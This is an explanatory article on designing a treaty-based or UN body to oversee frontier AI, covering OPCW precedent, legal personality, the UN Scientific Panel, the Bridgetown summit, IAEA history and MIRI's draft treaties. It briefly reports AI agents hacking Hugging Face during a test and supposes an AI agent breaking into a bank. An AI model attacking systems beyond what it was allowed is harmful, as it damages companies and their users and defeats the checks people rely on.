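# Designing a treaty body to oversee frontier AI: founding treaty, United Nations relationship and host state

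## How a treaty creates an international organisation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their development. A small number of companies do most of that development, under the laws of a few states, but the benefits and dangers reach everyone. This is one reason why some governments, researchers and AI developers want a standing international organisation to oversee it. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions. Some describe a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence but prescribes nothing, and others describe an agency that enforces limits on developers. The review argues that a new body might suit the novelty, stakes and technical features of advanced AI better than an existing body with extra duties. But it also notes that states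 have often stretched existing rules and institutions instead of founding new ones, and that the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

### Treaty, conference and organisation

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. By itself, it has no staff or budget. Many treaties add a conference of the parties, a recurring meeting where member states review how the treaty is working and negotiate further steps. The yearly climate conferences are the best known. A small office may also serve such a treaty, with a mandate mostly limited to support. *International AI Institutions* gives the Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention as an example.

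A founding treaty, often called a statute, gives an international organisation its own organs and a legal existence separate from its members. The World Health Organization is an international organisation, while the G7 and the G20 are only loose groupings of governments.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and, in *Article VIII*, establishes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The article makes every party to the treaty a member of the organisation and gives it three organs, including a conference. This structure is common, though other organisations use different names for the organs.

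The plenary is the organ in which every member state sits. In the OPCW this is the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year, with one vote for each member. It adopts the budget, decides what each state pays, elects the council and appoints the Director-General. Members first try to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they cannot, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours to seek consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority decides.

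The council is smaller and governs between plenary meetings. In the OPCW, the Conference elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two-year terms. Each region of the world has a fixed number of seats, and 16 of the 41 normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

The secretariat is the permanent staff under the Director-General. In the OPCW it includes the inspectors.

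When a violation is suspected, the Secretariat's staff establish the facts and governments decide what to do about them. If inspectors find something doubtful at a plant, the Secretariat must inform the Council if it cannot clear the matter up with the state concerned. The Council then consults the state and may ask it to put matters right within a set time. If that is not enough, the Council can inform all the parties or take the case to the Conference with recommendations. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, the Council must take the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

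### Legal personality and implied powers

An organisation needs legal personality to hire those inspectors, rent an office or sign an agreement with a government. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, make agreements and bring claims in one's own name. The classic authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from a UN organ rather than deciding a case between two states. In December 1948, after what it called a series of tragic events, the General Assembly asked whether the United Nations could itself bring an international claim against a state responsible for an injury to one of its agents. The question covered both the organisation's own loss and that of the victim or the victim's heirs.

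The UN Charter did not expressly say whether the United Nations had international legal personality, so the International Court of Justice reasoned from what the Charter had set up. The members had given the organisation organs and special tasks. They had promised to assist it and to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and had granted it legal capacity and immunities on their own territory. It had since become a party to treaties, including a 1946 convention on its immunities. The Court held that only "a large measure of international personality" could explain all this, and that the United Nations was therefore a subject of international law, able to hold rights and bring claims to defend them. It added that this did not make the organisation a state, still less a "super-State". A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while an organisation's rights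 and duties depend on its purposes and functions, as specified or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice.

The Charter does not expressly give the United Nations the power to claim on the victim's behalf, but the Court found that it does so by implication. The Court applied a principle that its predecessor had used for the International Labour Organization in 1926, under which an organisation has, besides its express powers, those that are "essential to the performance of its duties". Lawyers call these implied powers. The United Nations sends agents into dangerous places, and they need protection to work there. An agent's own government may be unable or unwilling to claim for him, and an agent who had to rely on it for protection might not stay independent of it. But an organisation has only the powers that its members gave it, expressly or by implication.

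According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's opinion, the judges agreed unanimously that the United Nations could claim for its own losses, and by 11 votes to 4 that it could also claim for the victim's. They also held that the United Nations had "objective" legal personality, which non-member states had to recognise.

The opinion helps an AI body, but it is a poor substitute for clear treaty text. A treaty that sets up organs and gives them tasks will probably create a legal person even if it never uses the term. Leaving powers unwritten is riskier. Four of the fifteen judges rejected even a compensation claim for an injured agent, and a right to enter a company's data centre would be far harder to imply. Legal personality also doesn't guarantee access to a court, since a tribunal can hear a claim against a state only if the states concerned consent. Finally, the Court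 was considering an organisation of about fifty-eight members, and its opinion gives much less support to a body founded by a dozen states that claims the same standing towards non-members.

### The three instruments

An organisation's legal position usually rests on three agreements, each with different parties.

The founding treaty is an agreement among the member states. It sets out the organisation's purposes, organs and powers, and should also include the members' duties to pay and to admit inspectors. It cannot bind a state that does not join. It also does not ordinarily bind companies directly. Its rules apply to a chemical manufacturer or an AI developer through the law of the state that has authority over the company. A treaty on frontier AI would depend heavily on these national laws.

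The relationship agreement between the organisation and the United Nations sets out the terms of their links, reporting and cooperation. In its agreement with the OPCW, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization* (2001), the United Nations recognises the OPCW as an independent, autonomous organisation. Such an agreement can open a channel to the Security Council, but it cannot make the Council act or give the organisation powers over its members that the founding treaty left out.

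The headquarters agreement is between the organisation and its host state, and covers premises, staff, entry, immunities and disputes. The introduction to the Union of International Associations' 1988 reprint of the *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* notes that new organisations and their hosts have frequently used this 1947 convention as a model. A headquarters agreement cannot protect anyone outside the host's territory, so an inspector abroad has to rely on the founding treaty or on a separate agreement with the state she is visiting.

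The organisation itself is a party to the second and third of these agreements, so it has to exist before it can sign them.

### The OPCW, step by step

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | The Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature in Paris; the signatories create a preparatory commission |
| 8 February 1993 | The commission opens its first session in The Hague |
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention enters into force |
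| 6 May 1997 | The Conference of the States Parties opens its first session |
| 14 May 1997 | The Conference approves the headquarters agreement |
| 22 May 1997 | The OPCW and the Netherlands conclude the headquarters agreement; the UN General Assembly authorises talks on a relationship agreement |
| 7 June 1997 | The headquarters agreement enters into force |
| 17 October 2000 | The United Nations and the OPCW sign the relationship agreement and start to apply it provisionally |
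| 17 May 2001 | The Conference approves the relationship agreement |
| 7 September 2001 | The UN General Assembly approves it; it enters into force that year |

A state normally signs a treaty to signal that it intends to join. It accepts the obligations later, by ratification, which often needs a vote in parliament. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force more than four years after it opened for signature, but the preparations did not have to wait. According to Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Paris conference also approved a resolution and a text on a preparatory commission, a temporary body of signatory states that builds an organisation before it starts work. The commission met within four weeks, by which time 137 states had signed, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993).

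*The preparatory commission*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the treaty's negotiators to architects and the commission to the construction crew. The OPCW's *Matters Related to the Transfer of Property, Functions and Recommendations* (1997) records about 15,000 items of equipment that the commission had bought, three quarters of them already in use by trainee inspectors, and a laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague. The commission had also negotiated the headquarters agreement with the Dutch government. According to the OPCW's decision on that agreement (1997), the commission's approval of the draft became final in January 1997, more than three months before the Convention took effect.

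The commission could not sign that agreement for the OPCW because the OPCW did not yet exist. Two weeks before the Convention entered into force, SIPRI (1997), the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 162 signatures and 74 ratifications. The Convention required the Conference to meet within 30 days of entry into force, and it met after seven. The OPCW's *Agenda* (1997) put the election of the Executive Council before the appointment of the Director-General, because the Council has to recommend a candidate. The organisation had no one to sign for it until the Director-General was appointed.

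On 14 May the Conference approved the headquarters agreement, which means it consented to the text, and asked the Director-General to sign it. Conclusion, the act that binds the organisation, followed on 22 May, and the agreement took effect on 7 June, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Organisation* (1997), an entry in the Dutch treaty database. By then the OPCW had existed for 39 days.

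It could move that fast because the commission had spent the previous four years preparing. The Conference approved more than 70 decisions at its first session, most of which the commission had already taken, Leklem reports in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. The commission ended with that session, and a transfer protocol passed its property, debts and functions to the OPCW and preserved the accrued benefits of staff who moved across.

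The relationship agreement could wait because the Convention already obliged the Council to take the gravest and most urgent cases to the United Nations. The two organisations signed the agreement more than three years after the General Assembly's mandate. They signed before either had formally approved it, even though the Convention requires the Conference to approve an agreement before the Council concludes it. The agreement applied provisionally until those approvals, and the Conference had endorsed a draft earlier, according to a September 2000 decision of the OPCW's Executive Council.

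Agreements on the OPCW's immunities in each member state were also delayed, with worse results. The Convention left the details to separate agreements with each state, and the Conference was to approve drafts at its first session. According to the OPCW's account of its legal agreements, the preparatory commission could not reach consensus on a text, so the Secretariat has had to negotiate with one state at a time. The first agreement to take effect was with Latvia, in March 2001. Kenya signed in 2001, but its agreement did not take effect until 2015. The OPCW's list, whose latest date is from 2020, shows 44 agreements in force, none of them with the United States, China or Russia. States without an agreement must still grant the OPCW the immunities "necessary" for its work, but their own courts may have to decide what that means.

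Inspectors on mission avoided this problem because the negotiators wrote their protection into the Convention's Verification Annex. No state may arrest or detain them, and their papers, samples and equipment are inviolable. Writing provisions into the treaty itself seems the safer method for anything an organisation needs on its first day.

### What independence requires

An oversight body is of little use if the states under inspection can steer it. Four things protect it.

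The staff must be independent of any one member and of outside interests such as companies, but not of the membership as a whole. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General, inspectors and other staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside source, and each state must not try to influence them. They still answer to the Conference and the Council, which are made up of governments.

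The organisation's funding cannot depend on the goodwill of the states or companies with most to lose from an inspection. OPCW members must pay assessed contributions, which are shares of the budget set by the United Nations scale and adjusted for the difference in membership. A member whose arrears reach two full years' contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. This penalty is mild, because a large contributor can withhold a good deal of money before it applies.

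Physical and legal protections keep states from using police, courts and tax authorities to put pressure on the organisation. In The Hague, Dutch officials may not enter the OPCW's headquarters without the Director-General's permission, although they may presume it for fire protection if nobody can reach him in time. Immunity is meant to protect the organisation's work rather than the individual official. Under the 1947 convention that UIA reprints, an agency must waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests.

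Access to information is the hardest of the four to supply from outside the founding treaty. A host state can protect the organisation's building and the United Nations can receive its reports, but neither can give inspectors access to a plant in another country. The Convention gives the OPCW a right to verify, but inspections must be as unintrusive as the task allows, and the organisation may request only the data it needs and must protect what it learns. Practical terms are worked out later for each site. According to the OPCW, the team at a first inspection begins work on a facility agreement to govern every later visit, using models that the Conference has approved. These agreements are compulsory for all chemical weapons facilities, but for some commercial plants the Secretariat and the state can agree to do without one.

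## The case for a body inside the United Nations

The United Nations already has most of the protections that the OPCW had to negotiate for itself. Its 193 members must pay assessed contributions, and its staff may not take instructions from governments. More than 160 states have joined the 1946 convention on its immunities, including the United States, China and Russia, none of which appears on the OPCW's list of immunity agreements. An AI body inside the United Nations would have these protections from its first day, but it would still lack access to information.

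Universal membership also gives a say to states that have no AI industry but live with its effects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that the United Nations has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complains that small states often have no voice in rules that affect them. She agreed with an interviewer that if an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, its developer should bear the cost, and that Barbados should be able to shut off a company's models in an emergency. Governments that host the developers have less reason to make either demand.

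Guterres also wants to prevent incompatible rules. He said in February that without a common baseline "fragmentation wins", and that different regional standards will raise costs and weaken safety, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026).

A body inside the United Nations could also be set up faster. The General Assembly could create it by a resolution, which no state can veto and which, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, parliaments do not have to ratify.

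### An organ or an agency

No single kind of UN body has all these advantages. States could create one in two ways, with very different powers.

The General Assembly could create a body quickly by resolution and give it staff, money and a mandate, but outside the UN's own administration the Assembly can only make recommendations to states. The body could publish assessments, collect incident reports and test models that developers chose to submit, but it could not make a state admit inspectors. The Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating chemical and biological weapons, which rests on a 1987 Assembly resolution, has the same weakness. Syria itself asked for an investigation in March 2013, then argued for months over where the team could go, and inspectors did not enter the country until August. Within the United Nations, only the Security Council could impose inspections on an unwilling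 state, and the United States and China each have a veto there.

The slower way is to create a specialised agency, an autonomous organisation with its own treaty, such as the World Health Organization. The treaty could oblige members to admit inspectors. But it would bind only the states that ratified it, so the agency would start without universal membership, and setting it up would take years. The agency would also need a relationship agreement with the UN, which both it and the General Assembly would have to approve.

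| | Organ created by resolution | Specialised agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A General Assembly vote | A treaty that each member ratifies |
| Members | All UN members | The states that join |
| Inspection | Only with the state's consent | Compulsory, if the treaty provides for it |
| Money | A share of the UN budget, plus donations | Its own assessed contributions, plus donations |
| Head | The Secretary-General usually appoints or nominates one | The agency's members choose one |
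| Changes to the mandate | Another Assembly resolution | Amendment under the treaty's own rules |
| Immunities | The 1946 convention | The 1947 convention, or the agency's own treaty |

An agency is better protected from the UN's own politics than an organ, because a majority in the Assembly could end an organ's mandate in a single session. But the agency's immunities would probably be weaker at first. States accept the 1947 convention separately for each agency, and the United States is not a party to it, so an inspector in California would depend on the agency's own treaty or on American domestic law for immunity.

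States could also start with a UN organ and convert it into a specialised agency later. The General Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1966, states adopted a constitution for it in 1979, and it became a specialised agency in 1985. The drawback for frontier AI is that the body would get the power to inspect only at the end of that sequence.

### The Panel and the Global Dialogue

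The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in 2023, considered an agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), said that states might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, it proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with helping to create the panel and the dialogue.

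The General Assembly set them up through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its main product is a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report that draws together existing research. The panel has no right to test a model or demand a developer's records.

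The UN recruits Panel members through an open call. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, weighing expertise, region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said he chose the first Panel from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's own technology office. The United States called the process "nontransparent". The rules limit any one country's influence, but the Secretary-General has considerable control over the list.

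The Panel first met in March 2026. On 1 July, Guterres launched its preliminary report at a United Nations press conference with the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the Panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". According to Hickok and colleagues, the report also presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions.

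In September, after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, the Panel said that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI. This looks much closer to the conditions in which the Advisory Body thought states might need a stronger institution. In November the Panel added a brief on the value of testing AI systems in each country's own languages, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many of them.

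The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and other groups discuss AI and hear the Panel's report, and the co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

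Attendance is the Dialogue's clearest achievement so far. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for training and expertise, a global AI fund and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. These were his own initiatives, and governments had not negotiated them. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. The General Assembly will draw on these in a review at its following session, when it may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms.

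Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told UN News (2025) that the two bodies were "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance." So far, neither has any power over developers or states.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety that the United Nations and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

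The proposed "independent oversight" is much more modest than the inspectorate the phrase suggests. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill said before the summit, describing a framework that countries could use to build their own national safety systems, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In his opening speech, Guterres also rejected a single approach for every country and asked instead for common terms and comparable assessments, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Such a framework could make test results easier to compare, but it could not give an outside evaluator the right to see a model that its developer or home state wanted to withhold.

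Governments responded with general support but few commitments. The organisers had not planned a negotiated text. In their closing declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, the hosts urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. It contained no firm pledges of money, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres is seeking about three billion dollars in initial pledges for his AI fund, but the declaration named no donors.

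Some governments brought their own initiatives. Norway and Finland had issued a call to control frontier AI models. Twenty-two countries adopted it in September, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by the week of the summit. Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. President Emmanuel Macron of France sent a video message about his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He proposed requiring companies to accept its principles to gain market access. The minister from the United Arab Emirates spoke mainly about languages, heritage and her country's own AI models, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

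Before the summit, the UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to take part. Afterwards, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

### Slow procedure, small budgets and reluctant powers

The United Nations is slow even when it does not need a treaty. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* recounts that states agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2024 and settled their terms in August 2025, after several months of negotiation. The preliminary report came 21 months after the original decision. That is quicker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Panel only has to summarise research. A resolution on anything more intrusive would probably take longer to negotiate.

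Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that he expects little material change at the United Nations in the short run. The planned review, in 2027 or 2028, is the only point at which both bodies could get "more teeth". But he points out that any member state can propose a new resolution at any time, and that smaller coalitions can act on urgent problems, as France, Spain and UNICEF have done on child safety. UN procedure therefore allows faster action, provided a majority wants it.

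Funding is a harder problem. The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026, and resolution 79/325 provides for staff support only "within existing resources". Supporters can reply that the UN already employs much of the expertise. For example, the ITU, UNESCO and the technology envoy's office jointly serve the Dialogue. Borrowed staff may be enough for an annual report and a two-day meeting, but an inspectorate needs its own specialists and equipment.

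The resolution also encourages donations from states, foundations and the private sector, and requires that they be made public. Disclosure would show when an AI company was funding the body that assesses its products, but the conflict of interest would remain. A UN organ with oversight duties would need a guaranteed share of the regular budget and a ban on money from developers.

The most serious objection is that the states with the leading developers may refuse to cooperate. At a February summit in India, the head of the American delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). Oweke calls persuading the American government and its allies to trust the United Nations "an extremely uphill task". But he also notes that the United States produced the first General Assembly resolution on AI and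 that China followed with its own. Both countries let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. These actions suggest they will accept a UN forum, but are weak evidence that they would accept UN inspectors.

Some supporters therefore propose a narrower role for the United Nations. Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and their home governments have the power to slow AI development, but that the United Nations can protect everyone else's interests. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would have national governments handle what they can and the United Nations concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. An organ created by resolution could start this work soon, using whatever information states and companies agreed to report.

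States without AI developers also have some leverage as customers. Mottley wants the power to switch off a model to be "a condition of the sale", and Macron's proposal would apply similar pressure through access to markets. Barbados alone could not impose such terms on a large developer, but a group that included the European Union might. The group would not need a UN body, although common UN tests could help its members agree on what to demand.

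## The case for a separate inspectorate linked to the United Nations

Many people who want compulsory inspection favour a new treaty organisation with its own inspectors, council and budget, which would report to the United Nations without taking orders from it. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. A candidate to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General has also compared AI regulation to nuclear regulation, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Norway and Finland have called for an international agency to oversee frontier AI, along with independent evaluations and compulsory risk assessments before release, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

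### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, an American government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, concluded that inspection alone could not stop other countries from building them. If governments ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would constantly have to tell civil work from military work, and rivals would not trust their findings. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself, so that any national plant would be a warning sign.

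Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a version of this plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the authority and added sanctions for states that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and he refused to give up the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. In December the Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect.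 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

President Dwight Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal to the General Assembly in December 1953. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would share it out for power stations, medicine and farming. The United States negotiated the agency's statute first with its allies and uranium suppliers, and then with a wider group that included the Soviet Union and India. A conference at UN headquarters adopted it in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957.

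The IAEA received very little of the authority that Baruch had proposed. It does not own mines or run weapons plants. Its statute provides for inspection of the projects it supports and any others that states place under its control, so joining did not by itself open a country's whole nuclear industry to inspection. The agency's board can cut off help to a state that breaks the rules, but for anything stronger it must report to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. The American and Soviet arsenals stayed outside the system.

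These concessions made agreement possible. By 1953 both powers had the bomb, and an agency that left their weapons alone threatened neither of them. Other countries would get reactors, material and training in return for accepting inspectors. India complained that the controls would apply only to countries that needed help, and the negotiators softened the text. Members without nuclear weapons did not have to accept inspection of all their civil nuclear material until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from this requirement.

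This history is a problem for proposals to create an IAEA for AI. The IAEA's founders got agreement by leaving out the most dangerous programmes of the two strongest states. An inspectorate for frontier AI would have to start with the United States and China, because their companies build the most capable systems. Politically, it looks more like the failed plan of 1946 than the IAEA.

### The International Superintelligence Agency

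The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, argues that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. It has drafted two versions of a treaty to prevent this. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses. But they spell out institutions that most other proposals leave vague.

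The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so the treaty would also ban large training runs and some kinds of research. An International Superintelligence Agency would check that states complied. Article III gives the agency the same three kinds of organ as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

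The Conference of the Parties and the assessed contributions closely follow the OPCW's, but the Executive Council rather than the Conference appoints the Director-General. The Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council each have a seat but no veto, and the other ten seats go to elected states from different regions. The Technical Secretariat has divisions for tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and controlling research.

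The Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the treaty. A government that suspects another of a breach first raises the matter with that government and tells the Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that does not resolve the complaint, the Council can ask the Secretariat for evidence and can send inspectors to a suspect site by majority vote. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

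Since the five permanent members have one vote each, the others could outvote a great power that broke the treaty. Baruch wanted a similar arrangement. But the Council has no forces of its own, so the draft relies on its members for enforcement. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, even against countries that never joined. Except in emergencies, it should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

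This is the weakest part of the draft. It rests on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not accept that it covers a strike on a data centre to prevent a future danger. The draft also seems to let a government act on its own reading of the evidence. A state that doubted the inspectors could act without them, and it is hard to see why its target would then keep admitting them.

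### The computing limits and the November 2025 version

The institute published the other version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It keeps the main limits but changes who governs.

Both versions measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. They ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The website draft sets a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. These limits are well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using that model, but nobody could train another on that scale.

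Both versions also require owners to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed the website draft gives for an H100, they would need two years at full capacity to perform 10²⁴ operations, about 73 days to reach the 10²³ limit on post-training, and a week to reach 10²². A hidden cluster just under the 16-chip threshold could hardly train a large new model, but it could break the rule on post-training.

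In the November version, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may later add other states with power over AI development. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and the checks. The agreement also supports each country's own efforts to verify what the other is doing. Scher and colleagues argue that fewer governments can change the rules faster, and that no agreement can work without these two. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

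A council of only the United States and China would have no neutral members. If the United States accused China of a breach and China denied it, nobody could outvote either country, so each would in practice have the veto that the website draft removes. The larger council is better for an inspectorate that other countries are supposed to trust, though the two governments seem more likely to accept the smaller one.

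States could also copy the institutions and leave out the ban. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* describes an agency that would keep a global evidence base, support common testing standards and share information about frontier risks, but would not license every model. The agency could build on the existing network of national AI institutes. The Nordic proposal goes further by making risk assessments compulsory. An agency with that job would spend most of its time on developers' models and test results and much less on counting chips.

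### Robinson and Üzümcü

On 17 September 2026, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Üzümcü headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018.

Both had already asked for binding limits in September 2025, when they signed a call from the campaign AI Red Lines for governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI and to enforce the prohibitions. Üzümcü said then that preventing "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity" was a vital common interest, according to CoinGeek. According to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, the call envisaged enforcement through a treaty, national regulators, and an international technical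 body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, that would run standard checks on companies.

Robinson's position has hardened. As chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders, she compared AI to the start of the nuclear age in 1945, in the group's *Elders urge global co-operation*. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, she told The Elders' readers that safety could not depend on voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries. By November 2026 she wanted development to stop while governments built proper institutions, saying "Pause it definitely" in an interview reported in The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

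The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear plants because states have signed agreements that let it in. The World Health Organization, by contrast, cannot send a team into a country with an outbreak unless the government agrees. An AI body modelled on the WHO would be no better placed to inspect developers than one created by a General Assembly resolution. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is probably the most useful of the three to copy, because its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites.

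### How far the nuclear and chemical analogies hold

IAEA inspectors spend much of their time accounting for uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs kilograms of either, and making them takes large, distinctive plants. OPCW inspectors look for listed chemicals and the equipment that produces them. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that a thief can copy without leaving a gap in anyone's inventory, and the copy works as well as the original.

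MIRI proposes inspecting the chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and the supply chain runs through a few companies, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Older chips would be harder to find, so Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for them through supply records, power use and whistleblowers. Chips seem a fair parallel to uranium as long as training dangerous systems takes that many.

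The parallel is poor once someone has trained a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. A system that is dangerous because it can carry out cyberattacks may already exist. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its cyberattack capabilities. A limit on new training would not stop anyone from running a stolen copy of Mythos.

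Ownership is another difference. When the IAEA began, governments owned or closely controlled most nuclear material, so a state that accepted inspection was mainly opening its own facilities. The chemical precedent is closer to AI, since private companies own most of the plants that could make precursors. But the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves nearly all of a chemical company's business alone, while MIRI's treaty would stop the leading AI developers from training better models, which is their main business. Some of their chief executives have called for a slower pace, but accepting a halt that could last decades would be a much bigger step.

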